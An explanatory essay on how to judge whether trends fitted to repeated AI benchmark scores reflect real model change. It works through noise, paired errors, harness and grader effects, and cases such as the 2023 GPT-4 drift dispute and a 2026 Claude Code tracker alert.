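# Reading fitted trends across evaluation runs as evidence of real change in a model

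## What does a fitted trend across evaluation runs show?

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of questions or tasks, stated conditions under which the model attempts them, and a rule for marking the answers. An evaluation run applies the evaluation once to one model and yields one score, most often the percentage of questions the model got right. Developers, researchers and companies that build on other firms' models repeat the same evaluation every week or month, or run it on each new model as it comes out. Many then plot the scores against time and fit a trend, a line or curve that lies as close as possible to the points. People conclude that the model is improving if the trend rises and getting worse if it falls.

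The line summarises scores. Whether the model changed is a further question, and the answer depends on everything else that went into each score.

### What goes into a score

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training fixes these numbers, and software uses them to turn one text into another. Nobody can score the weights alone. Someone has to choose questions, wrap them in a prompt (the instructions and layout around each question) and pick sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each next word. Tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps also need a harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and limits. All of this runs on some hardware. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides which answers count as correct.

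In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests on models, examined each step in this chain. One of its examples was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that is about as simple as such tests get. Four public programs for running it word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran one open model under different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce on 198 questions. Older models could be more sensitive. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports dramatically different results from the same model after small changes to the prompt.

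The harness matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 repair jobs on real software, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, under six different allowances of computing resources. With the same harness and tasks, the model scored 6 percentage points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest.

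Even the marking involves choices that have nothing to do with the model. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models, it marked persistently failed requests as wrong answers, so an overloaded server lowered the model's score.

### Two kinds of series

Some series repeat a test on a single named model or service, such as the same model name at the same provider every Monday. The provider can change what runs under that name, so the trend may not be flat even though the name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) list what can change: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), the software and the graphics processors. They sent hourly requests to 189 such services for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers. Their method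 detects shifts in the outputs but does not try to distinguish between these sources of change.

Other series run across successive models, or across checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. The weights in these series differ, but it remains to be shown how much of the difference in score they account for. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of three generations of open chat models, averages the change in percentage points from each generation to the next and compares the result with a reference in which no generation differs from its neighbour. This is a sensible precaution against chance, but it does not protect against a test that changed along with the models.

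Test set-ups often change between runs. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026) describes how they varied in companies' published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged over 5, at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI reported on a subset of 477 tasks. Fitting a trend to the published scores would treat all these set-ups as one test. OpenAI later stopped using the test, partly because of contamination. Its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argued that gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had been trained on.

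### Fitting the line

Suppose a team runs the same test on one named service in five successive months and records scores of 60, 62, 61, 65 and 67. The usual way to fit a line to these scores is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A month's residual is its actual score minus the line's value for that month. Squaring stops misses above the line from cancelling misses below it, and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

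Its slope has a simple formula. With t for the month and y for the score, and a bar over a letter for an average,

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The average month is 3 and the average score is 63. The months differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the scores differ from theirs by −3, −1, −2, 2 and 4. Multiplying each month's difference by the matching score's difference and adding the products gives 6 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 8 = 17. The squared month differences add up to 10. The slope is 17/10, or 1.7 points a month, and the line passes through 63 in month 3.

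| Month | Score | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 59.6 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 62 | 61.3 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 61 | 63.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 65 | 64.7 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 67 | 66.4 | +0.6 |

The squared residuals add up to 5.1, compared with 34 for a flat line at the average of 63. R-squared is therefore 1 − 5.1/34 = 0.85, which means the sloping line accounts for 85% of the spread of the scores around their average.

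An R-squared of 0.85 means that the fitted line accounts for 85% of the variance in the scores. Readers often take it as stronger evidence than it is. It is not the probability that the trend is real, and it doesn't measure how much of the variance is due to the model. With only two unequal scores, R-squared is always exactly 1, because a straight line can pass through any two points. It also doesn't show how far the slope might have moved by chance. An analyst needs the slope's standard error for that.

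The fitted line also doesn't establish that the scores rose steadily. The same five scores can be described as a single jump at the end of month 3, with no change before or after it. The first three scores average 61 and the last two average 66. The squared residuals around those two averages add up to 4, compared with 5.1 for the line, so R-squared is 0.88. The single jump fits slightly better than the steady climb, though it has the advantage that its date was chosen after looking at the scores. Steady gains suggest a gradual process, whereas a jump would be a reason to check the change log for month 4.

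The fit cannot identify a cause, because it uses only five dates and five scores. The provider may have retrained the model, or the team may have moved the test to machines with more memory or replaced a strict grader with a lenient one. In each case, the same scores would give 1.7 and 0.85. The fit shows only the direction and average rate of change of the scores over those five months. Even that rate is a poor guide outside this period, since the line would pass 100% in month 25 if extended.

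Analysts must do much of this interpretation without official guidance. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test AI, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. The US standards agency NIST introduced its own draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

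### What might have changed

"The model got better" can mean at least four things. The weights may have changed. The served system may have changed, which includes the weights and the settings, system prompt, harness and machines that a user's request passes through. The model's behaviour may have changed, meaning what it does with a given prompt. Or its capability may have changed, meaning what it can do under suitable prompting. A model that can solve a problem may still fail when asked in a particular way.

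A trend in evaluation results may not match the change in a model's weights. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on chosen material, so the weights changed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers to the test questions looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave answers that worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would have found a flat trend across models whose answers with reasoning off were getting worse. An evaluator who switched reasoning off halfway through a series of runs on one of the harmfully trained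 models would have seen a drop even though the weights hadn't changed. Kaplan used two small models and induced the drift on purpose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial services, but test settings can hide or mimic a change in weights there too.

Outsiders who test commercial services cannot inspect the weights, so they may guess at the cause when the output changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June on a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same protocol and model name. The measured quantity averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, and the paper calls a silent model update the "only plausible explanation". The statistics support a change in the output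 but cannot identify its source. A changed default setting or a fault in reading the replies might also produce exactly zero in all eight runs.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) draws a different conclusion from similar evidence. Database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed its checks one day and failed one the next, and the authors suspected silent changes to the infrastructure. One failure on one function is weak evidence for any cause, since models answer the same request differently from one run to the next.

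So anyone who claims a change has to specify what changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares a hosted model's answers in June and August under one fixed version name, and finds that some measures moved while others held still. It concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", though testers outside the company have to trust that the weights were pinned at all. They can vouch only for the change in behaviour, which may be all a user of the service needs to know about. A regulator needs to know whether the system now being served is the one that passed its safety review, and someone forecasting what AI will soon be able to do needs to know about capability. A falling trend line could matter to all three without being enough to answer any of their questions.

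### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known dispute of this kind involves models that are long superseded. In July 2023, the computer scientists Chen, Zaharia and Zou released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They had given the same tests to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked whether a number was prime. GPT-4 was right on 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and on 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts.

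The results covered only two dates, and a straight line fits any two points exactly, so strictly there was no trend to fit. Such a line would have had a slope of about −32 points a month and a perfect R-squared. The public read the result as a trend anyway. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was deteriorating, and the result gave them a number to support that suspicion. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...*, a report for Fortune, described the test as asking the model repeatedly about one number, 17077, but the test used 500 different numbers, with 17077 as the example.

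All 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the score was therefore just the percentage of times the model answered "prime". A program that always answers "prime" would get 100% and one that always answers "composite" would get 0%, though neither can do any mathematics. So they also tested the model on 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They interpreted this as GPT-4 guessing both times, with its default guess changing from "prime" to "composite".

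They also objected to the code test. Chen and colleagues had asked for solutions to 50 easy programming problems, "the code only", and counted a solution as a success if it ran as delivered. The June version tended to surround its code with formatting marks, which chat windows use to display code neatly. The code would not run with the marks left in. The first version of the study did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

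Narayanan and Kapoor supported both objections with an argument about training. Chatbots get their capabilities from pre-training, they wrote, which takes months and which nobody repeats for an existing model. Fine-tuning is inexpensive, happens regularly, and mostly alters behaviour. They therefore expected behaviour to change while capability stayed roughly the same, and they found nothing in the study that conflicted with this. The argument describes how developers built chatbots in 2023. It gives a reason to expect steady capability, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, and they appropriately concluded only that the study contained no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability.

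Chen and colleagues revised the study and conceded points on both tests. The new prime test has 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. They now report that the June version answered "composite" almost every time, and they cite Narayanan and Kapoor for a similar finding. For code, the share of solutions that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. When they removed the text that was not code from the same answers, the share rose from 52% to 70%, a gain of nine problems out of 50.

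A model that calls nearly everything prime should score about 50% on a balanced test, not 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls numbers with those endings composite and everything else prime would get every prime and about 67% of the composites right, for a total of about 84%. The match may be a coincidence, but the published March answers fit the rule. GPT-4 was right about 16450 and 9175, and wrong about 4323, which is divisible by 3.

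The model's behaviour still changed a lot between March and June. The prompt told it to think step by step. In March it did, in replies that averaged 638 characters, and the instruction raised accuracy by 24.4 points over a prompt without it. In June the replies averaged 4 characters and the instruction raised accuracy by 0.1 points. These results don't show how well the June version could have done if another prompt had got it to write out the steps.

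The revision keeps the central claim that the behaviour of a service can change substantially within months, and the evidence for that is good. On a survey of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When the authors ran each version twice, the two runs disagreed on only 2.8% of answers for one version and 7.0% for the other. They also keep some of the language of decline, and propose that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would explain several of the falls. This claim is less well supported. Their most dramatic figure is a drop from 99.5% to 0.5% on an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets, but by their own account the June version did use the brackets and only capitalised the first letter. Another test points the opposite way. On questions that required searching Wikipedia through a standard harness, GPT-4 rose from 1.2%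 to 37.8%, which the authors attribute to the March version often failing to write its replies in the format the harness required.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the change could still cause harm. People build products around the way a model responds, and a change in its behaviour can feel much like a loss of capability to them. For a company whose software ran GPT-4's code exactly as it arrived, the figure that mattered in June was 10%, regardless of whether the code inside the formatting marks worked.

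## Can chance alone produce the trend?

An unchanged model still gets a different score when it is tested on new questions, and usually a slightly different one on the same questions. A line fitted to such scores is almost never exactly flat, and the slope's standard error measures how steep chance alone tends to make it. For years, most scores were published without error bars. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied the usual statistical tools for experiments to evaluations, and much of the later work on the subject starts from it.

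### From the error of a score to the error of a slope

Think of the questions in a test as a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, of which the model would get a share p right. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The standard error (SE) is the square root of the result:

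SE of a score = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The five monthly scores of 60%, 62%, 61%, 65% and 67% averaged 63%. If each run used 200 freshly drawn questions, a single score has a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37 / 200), or 3.4 points. A model that stayed at 63% would score between about 56% and 70% in 95 runs out of 100. All five scores lie inside that range.

The slope is a weighted sum of the scores. In the example, the five months have weights of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. When the errors in the scores are independent, the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the separate variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. The squared weights add up to 0.1, which is one divided by Σ(t − t̄)². Hence

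SE of a slope = SE of a score / √Σ(t − t̄)²

In the example, the slope's standard error is 3.4/√10, or 1.08 points a month, so the slope of 1.7 is about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Analysts conventionally call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time. A slope at least as steep as the example's, up or down, would occur by chance in about 11% of unchanged models.

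The number of questions per run affects how many standard errors the slope is from zero, but not R-squared. With the same five scores, the slope would be half a standard error from zero at 20 questions a run and almost 16 at 20,000, with an R-squared of 0.85 in both cases. Adding months also shrinks the slope's standard error quickly, because Σ(t − t̄)² grows roughly with the cube of the number of runs. A slope of 1.7 sustained over ten monthly runs of 200 questions each would be 4.5 standard errors from zero.

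These formulas assume that questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about the same passage. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the calculation, which adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong. In the extreme case, a model answering ten questions on each of 20 passages gets all ten right or all ten wrong on each passage. The 200 questions then provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. According to the software library *evalci* (2026), which cites Miller, the clustered standard error is more than three times the ordinary one in some real evaluations.

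### Question noise and answer noise

Let pᵢ be the chance that the model gets question i right when someone asks it once. For some questions pᵢ is close to 1, for others close to 0, and many lie in between. The variance of a single answer then splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of pᵢ across questions produces question noise, because the score depends on how easy the drawn questions are. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) produces answer noise, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise and estimates both on many public tests.

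Two imaginary models show why the split matters. Both score 50% on average, but one always gives the same answer to a question and gets half of the pool right, while the other has an even chance of getting each question right. With 200 fresh questions in each run, both scores have a standard error of 3.5 points. If the evaluator reuses the same 200 questions, the consistent model gets the same score every time, while the other model's score still has a standard error of 3.5 points. Someone who reran the consistent model ten times would see no variation and might take its score to be exact. Wang gives an example of two consistent models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one always gets 50 right and the other always gets 52. A different 100 questions would typically move either score by 5, so the gap of 2 does not show that the second model is better.

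Answer noise is easy but expensive to measure on a fixed test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models under two harnesses on the 500 repair jobs of SWE-bench Verified. They used each model's usual temperature and a temperature of zero, which in theory removes all randomness from the choice of words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

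Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. One model's standard deviation across runs rose from 0.7 points at its usual temperature to 1.2 at zero. Small differences in the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic can change one word early in an attempt, and the rest of the attempt then differs too. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text. One model solved 34.4% of the jobs on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times, so it solved 37.4% of the jobs on some attempts but not others.

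The figure of 6.0 points overstates how much two runs typically differ, because the highest and lowest of ten runs lie about three standard deviations apart on average. The standard deviations in the study ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. These figures also exclude question noise, because every run used the same 500 jobs. Devstral-2, for example, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while the formula for 500 fresh jobs gives 2.2 points. Squaring both shows that answer noise accounts for about a quarter of the variance between runs on fresh jobs, and question noise for the rest.

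Rerunning a test and averaging the results reduces only the answer noise, which test publishers often overlook. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, bases its error bars on reruns of the same 89 tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyses the results of 17 models. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, but intervals that also allowed for the choice of tasks and differences between harnesses separated none. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* similarly finds, from 52,104 attempts on the test, that treating all attempts as independent makes confidence intervals half as wide as they should be.

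### What reusing the questions changes

Most trackers do reuse their questions, and for detecting change this is an advantage. If this month's test contains the same hard questions as last month's, their difficulty lowers both scores equally and drops out of the difference. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the marks that two runs give to the same question. The covariance is large when the runs succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. Paired comparison takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each question. With dᵢ for that difference (1, 0 or −1) and d̄ for the average,

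SE of a paired difference = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

Suppose the runs of months 1 and 5 used the same 200 questions and scored 60% and 67%, a gap of 14 questions. An analyst who ignores the pairing gets a standard error of 4.8 points, which makes the 7-point gap 1.5 standard errors. Now suppose that 19 questions went from wrong to right, 5 went from right to wrong, and the rest did not change. The paired standard error is 2.4 points, and the gap is 2.9 standard errors. If 48 questions had gone from wrong to right and 34 from right to wrong, the scores would be the same, but the paired standard error would be 4.5 points, barely smaller than the unpaired one. An analyst needs the marks for each question to tell these cases apart, so anyone who starts a series should keep them.

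In Wang's analysis of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% on separate draws of 164 problems must differ by 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging many answers to each problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes most of the question noise and averaging removes the answer noise. Across many tests, Wang finds that a paired difference with one answer per question has about the same standard error as a single score, so pairing typically halves the variance of a difference. This rule comes from comparing different models with similar scores on tests with right and wrong answers, but two runs of one unchanged model should agree at least as closely as those models do.

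The verdict on the five scores therefore depends on how the team chose its questions and how the analyst estimates the error:

| Basis for the error | Error of one score | Error of the slope | Slope in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fresh questions each month | 3.4 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| Same 200 questions, answer noise half of the variance | 2.4 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| Same 200 questions, answer noise a quarter of the variance | 1.7 | 0.54 | 3.1 |
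| Scatter of the five scores around the line | 1.3 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Half matches Wang's rule, and a quarter matches the Devstral-2 runs. Under either assumption, a slope that chance could easily produce with fresh questions is statistically significant with reused ones, even though the scores are the same.

The last row shows the method used by most spreadsheet and statistics programs, which have no information about the questions and so estimate the noise from the residuals. The squared residuals add up to 5.1. Dividing by 3 (five scores minus the two numbers that define a line) gives a variance of 1.7, or an error of 1.3 points per score. Because this estimate is imprecise, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 3.18 standard errors. The slope exceeds it, with a p-value of about 0.03.

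That p-value may be too small. The fit leaves only three spare data points for estimating the noise, so the 95% interval for the noise is wide, from 0.7 to 4.9 points, and includes the 3.4 points expected from fresh questions. If the team did draw fresh questions, the scores fell unusually close to a line by chance, as they would about one time in 15, and the program underestimated the noise. In that case, the error calculated from the number of questions is a better guide. If the team reused its questions, small residuals are expected and the p-value is roughly right.

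When the runs reuse the same questions, a better way to estimate the error than either of these is to fit a slope to each question's five marks separately. The average of the 200 slopes is the slope of the whole series, and their standard deviation divided by √200 is its standard error. This method uses all the pairing in the data. It also allows for the model improving on some kinds of question and getting worse on others, which matters if the conclusion is to hold beyond these 200.

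The same issue comes up when developers plot scores during training. Every point on the curve comes from the same questions, so its fluctuations reflect answer noise and the effects of training but not question noise. Wang calls the curve invalid in theory as a measure of error but often adequate in practice, because answer noise is usually larger than question noise once the comparison is paired. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and their difference on SWE-bench Verified was meaningless without pairing. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints as well raised it to 3.5.

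Messing argues that even careful standard errors of this kind are too small, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompt and grader. In a test of safety ratings and a test of political labelling, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included those choices, so the true uncertainty would be roughly two to three times what people report. This problem fully affects claims about how safe or capable a model is. It affects a trend less if every run used the same prompt and grader, because a grader that is equally harsh every month doesn't change the slope, just as a hard question doesn't. If someone changes the grader partway through, the trend is subject to the full error again.

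### The Claude Code alert of January 2026

Marginlab is a public tracker that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on 50 SWE-Bench-Pro tasks a day. At the end of January 2026 it flagged a statistically significant decline, from a baseline pass rate of 58% to about 54% over 30 days. Users who already felt that the tool was getting worse took the alert as confirmation, and the Hacker News discussion drew hundreds of comments.

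One day's score has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or 7.0 points. Daily movements of 10 points up or down are therefore normal, and the tracker set its daily threshold at 14 points. If the 1,500 attempts made over thirty days are independent, their mean has a standard error of 7.0/√30, or 1.3 points. A gap of 4 points from an exactly known baseline is then 3.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 600 months.

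A line fitted through the same 30 daily scores leads to a different conclusion. For 30 days, Σ(t − t̄)² is 2,247.5, so the slope has a standard error of 7.0/√2,247.5, or 0.15 points a day. Over the 29 days from the first score to the last, this comes to 4.3 points. A fitted fall of 4 points over the month would be less than one standard error, which is too small to treat as evidence of a real change.

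Both calculations use the same data, but they make different comparisons. The monthly mean is based on all 1,500 attempts and is compared with a number that has no error. The fitted change is the difference between late days and early days, so both sides have errors, and days in the middle of the month have little effect on the result. In a long series, the error of a fitted change is about 3.5 times that of the mean.

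The comparison with the baseline and the fitted trend also respond to different patterns. If the pass rate had dropped to 54% before the month began and stayed there, the mean would be 4 points below the 58% baseline and the fitted change would be zero. If it had slid evenly from 58% to 54% during the month, the mean would be only 2 points below. A steady slide from 58% would have to end at 50% to average 54%, and even that 8-point fall would be only 1.9 standard errors. So the alert could support a claim that Claude Code stood below its earlier level in January, but not that it got worse during January, which is how many people read it.

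The claim about an earlier level depends on the baseline, and no baseline is exact. If the 58% came from a single day of 50 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be 7.1 points instead of 1.3. If it came from ten days, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the gap would be 1.6 standard errors. The gap is significant only if the baseline includes at least about 960 attempts, or 19 days of testing. Marginlab's daily threshold of 14 points is close to 1.96 × 7.0, which treats the baseline as exact. The later *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists thresholds of 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The formula with an exact baseline gives 13.7, 5.2 and 2.6, so these thresholds also make no allowance for baseline error.

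The strength of the evidence also depends on which tasks the tracker used. A co-author of SWE-bench wrote in the discussion on frontpage that Marginlab seemed to run a subset of 50 tasks once a day. If those were the same 50 every day, and the baseline used them too, question noise cancels and the evidence for a change on those 50 tasks is stronger than the calculation above suggests. But if the baseline came from other tasks, the difference in difficulty never averages out. With question noise at half of the variance, 50 tasks leave an error of about 5 points from this source alone, which is more than the alleged decline. Another commenter noticed that the chart began on 8 January. If the data did too, a monthly figure published on 29 January covered at most 22 days, and the error of the mean was 1.5 points.

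A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. That fault could account for a 4-point drop in the 30-day mean only if it removed 120 points in total from the daily scores. Over three days, each day's score would have to fall by 40 points, from 58% to 18%. Over two days, each would have to fall by 60 points, which is impossible from a starting level of 58%. Even if the window held only 22 days, a three-day fault would have had to take 29 points off each day's score.

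A day at 18% would mean 9 tasks solved instead of 29. That drop would be obvious in the daily scores, but the commenters who studied the chart described scores that went up and down. A milder fault that lowered scores by 10 points on each of three days would have moved the monthly mean by 1 point. The harness fault was real and may have contributed to the alert, but it cannot explain most of a 4-point gap. The remaining explanations are chance, an unreliable baseline or some earlier change.

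The SWE-bench co-author recommended 300 tasks, run five or ten times a day. If answer noise accounts for half of the variance, five runs of 300 tasks would reduce the answer noise in a day's score from about 5 points to 0.9, but would cost 30 times as much.

### Repeated looks, many measures and correlated days

A 5% threshold sets the chance of a false alarm for one look, but people check a dashboard every day. If daily results are independent, an unchanged service has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of crossing the daily threshold at least once in 30 days. Checking a running total repeatedly adds less risk, because successive totals share most of their data, but ten equally spaced looks still raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. Marginlab reports significant differences over days, weeks and months, which creates three sets of opportunities for a false alarm, and one commenter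 on frontpage suggested correcting for multiple comparisons.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of looks. With 30 looks, each has to meet a threshold of 0.17%, or 3.1 standard errors. A daily score from 50 tasks would have to move by 22 points to meet it. The January gap, at 3.1 standard errors from a baseline treated as exact, would be right at the threshold. The correction is stricter than necessary for overlapping windows, but it shows how quickly a strong-looking result weakens when an analyst counts all the times it could have appeared.

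Watching many measures has the same effect. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score* (2026) describes a tracker that scores each model on seven aspects of coding, four of reasoning and three of tool use. If these 14 measures were independent and each had a 5% threshold, an unchanged model would cross at least one threshold about half the time. Related measures tend to move together, which makes the chance somewhat smaller for each model, but the site follows many models, which gives more opportunities for a false alarm. The tracker uses CUSUM (cumulative sum) to detect changes over time. The usual version adds up each day's shortfall from the expected score, less a small allowance, resets to zero whenever the total turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Analysts can account for repeated looks at one measure by setting the limit so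 that an unchanged service triggers an alarm, say, once a year, but they need a higher limit if they watch 14 measures.

Developers can select results before publishing them. Messing calculates the expected gain from publishing the best of several runs by multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by the expected maximum of that many random draws. For ten runs, the multiplier is about 1.5. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much noise, if a developer published a single run of last year's model and the best of ten runs of this year's, the new model would appear 2.3 points better on average even if it had not improved.

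All the calculations for Marginlab also assumed that daily errors are independent. But server load, a harness version used for a week, or a batch of unusually hard tasks can push scores in the same direction for several days in a row. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, thirty days hold about as much information as ten or eleven independent ones. The error of the monthly mean then rises from 1.3 to 2.2 points, and a 4-point gap from an exact baseline is no longer significant. Correlated errors also make fitted slopes less reliable, because a score that drifts up one week and down the next will often show a clear trend over any short window.

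Analysts can check whether daily errors are independent by correlating each day's residual with the next day's, but a month is too short for a sensitive check. With 30 days, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, so a true correlation of 0.3 would often go unnoticed. Kaplan uses repeated runs on the same day and on an unchanged model as a null test. These runs can establish how much of the variation is noise in the model's answers, but they reveal little about what varies from week to week.

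### Chance in the training of a model

In comparisons of checkpoints or successive models, chance also affects the training that comes before any test. Developers start a training run from random weights and feed in the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different final weights, and the resulting models can score differently.

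Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, misread their own results for weeks before they discovered how much the training seed could affect scores. They were fine-tuning open models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly improved, so they suspected the training data and built five more datasets. Eventually they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between training methods that they had been trying to explain. They had expected an error of 3.4 points either way from the choice of questions.

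Three runs are few, and the paper interprets the result more as an occasional failure of training than as a regular spread across runs. Part of the variation resembles the GPT-4 result on prime numbers. In the logic questions, a model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown". For one configuration, a new seed reduced the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model now answered "unknown" by default. The paper does not regard this drop as a loss of capability.

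With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, the number of training runs that each method needs is

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / Δ)²

where Δ is the difference to detect, 1.96 stands for the 5% threshold and 1.28 for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 runs per method, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could not afford either. A developer of a very large model usually trains it once.

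More test questions cannot solve this problem. With enough of them, an evaluator can be certain that the model scoring 68.7% is worse at this test than the one scoring 76.4%, and that this is a real difference between two sets of weights. But the difference can't be credited to the training method, which was the same for both models. Wang finds that the size of the effect depends on the test. On one set of factual questions, pairs of models that differed only in their seed showed significant differences more often than chance in the testing could explain, and on a test of everyday reasoning they showed them less often.

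The right standard error for a trend across successive models depends on the conclusion being drawn. Testing whether the newest model does better than its predecessor requires the paired standard error across questions. A claim that a developer's methods are improving, based on four successive models, rests on only four training runs, each affected by chance, so the noise should be estimated from the scatter of the four scores around the fitted line. This leaves two degrees of freedom, so the slope has to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant.

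## Can prompts, software, hardware or graders produce the trend?

More questions and runs reduce the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from changing a test condition during the series. If a team replaces its harness in June and the new one adds 4 points, every later score is about 4 points higher than it would have been with the old harness, however many questions the team asks.

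### How one change becomes a slope

Suppose a team tests an unchanged model once a month for a year, and its scores don't vary by chance. The model scores 60 in each of the first six months. The team then switches to a harness that adds 6 points, so the model scores 66 in each of the last six. A least-squares line through these scores has a slope of 0.76 points a month. The line rises 8.3 points from the first month to the last, which is more than the harness added.

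If the change comes after k of n equally spaced runs and adds Δ points, then

slope = 6k(n − k)Δ / (n(n² − 1))

R-squared = 3k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

Without noise, a change to the evaluation setup halfway through the year gives an R-squared of 0.76 whether it adds 6 points to the score or half a point, because the size of the change cancels out of the formula. A statistics program that estimates the noise from the residuals would put the fitted slope 5.6 standard errors from zero. This correctly rules out chance, but the slope comes from the change in setup and not from a change in the model.

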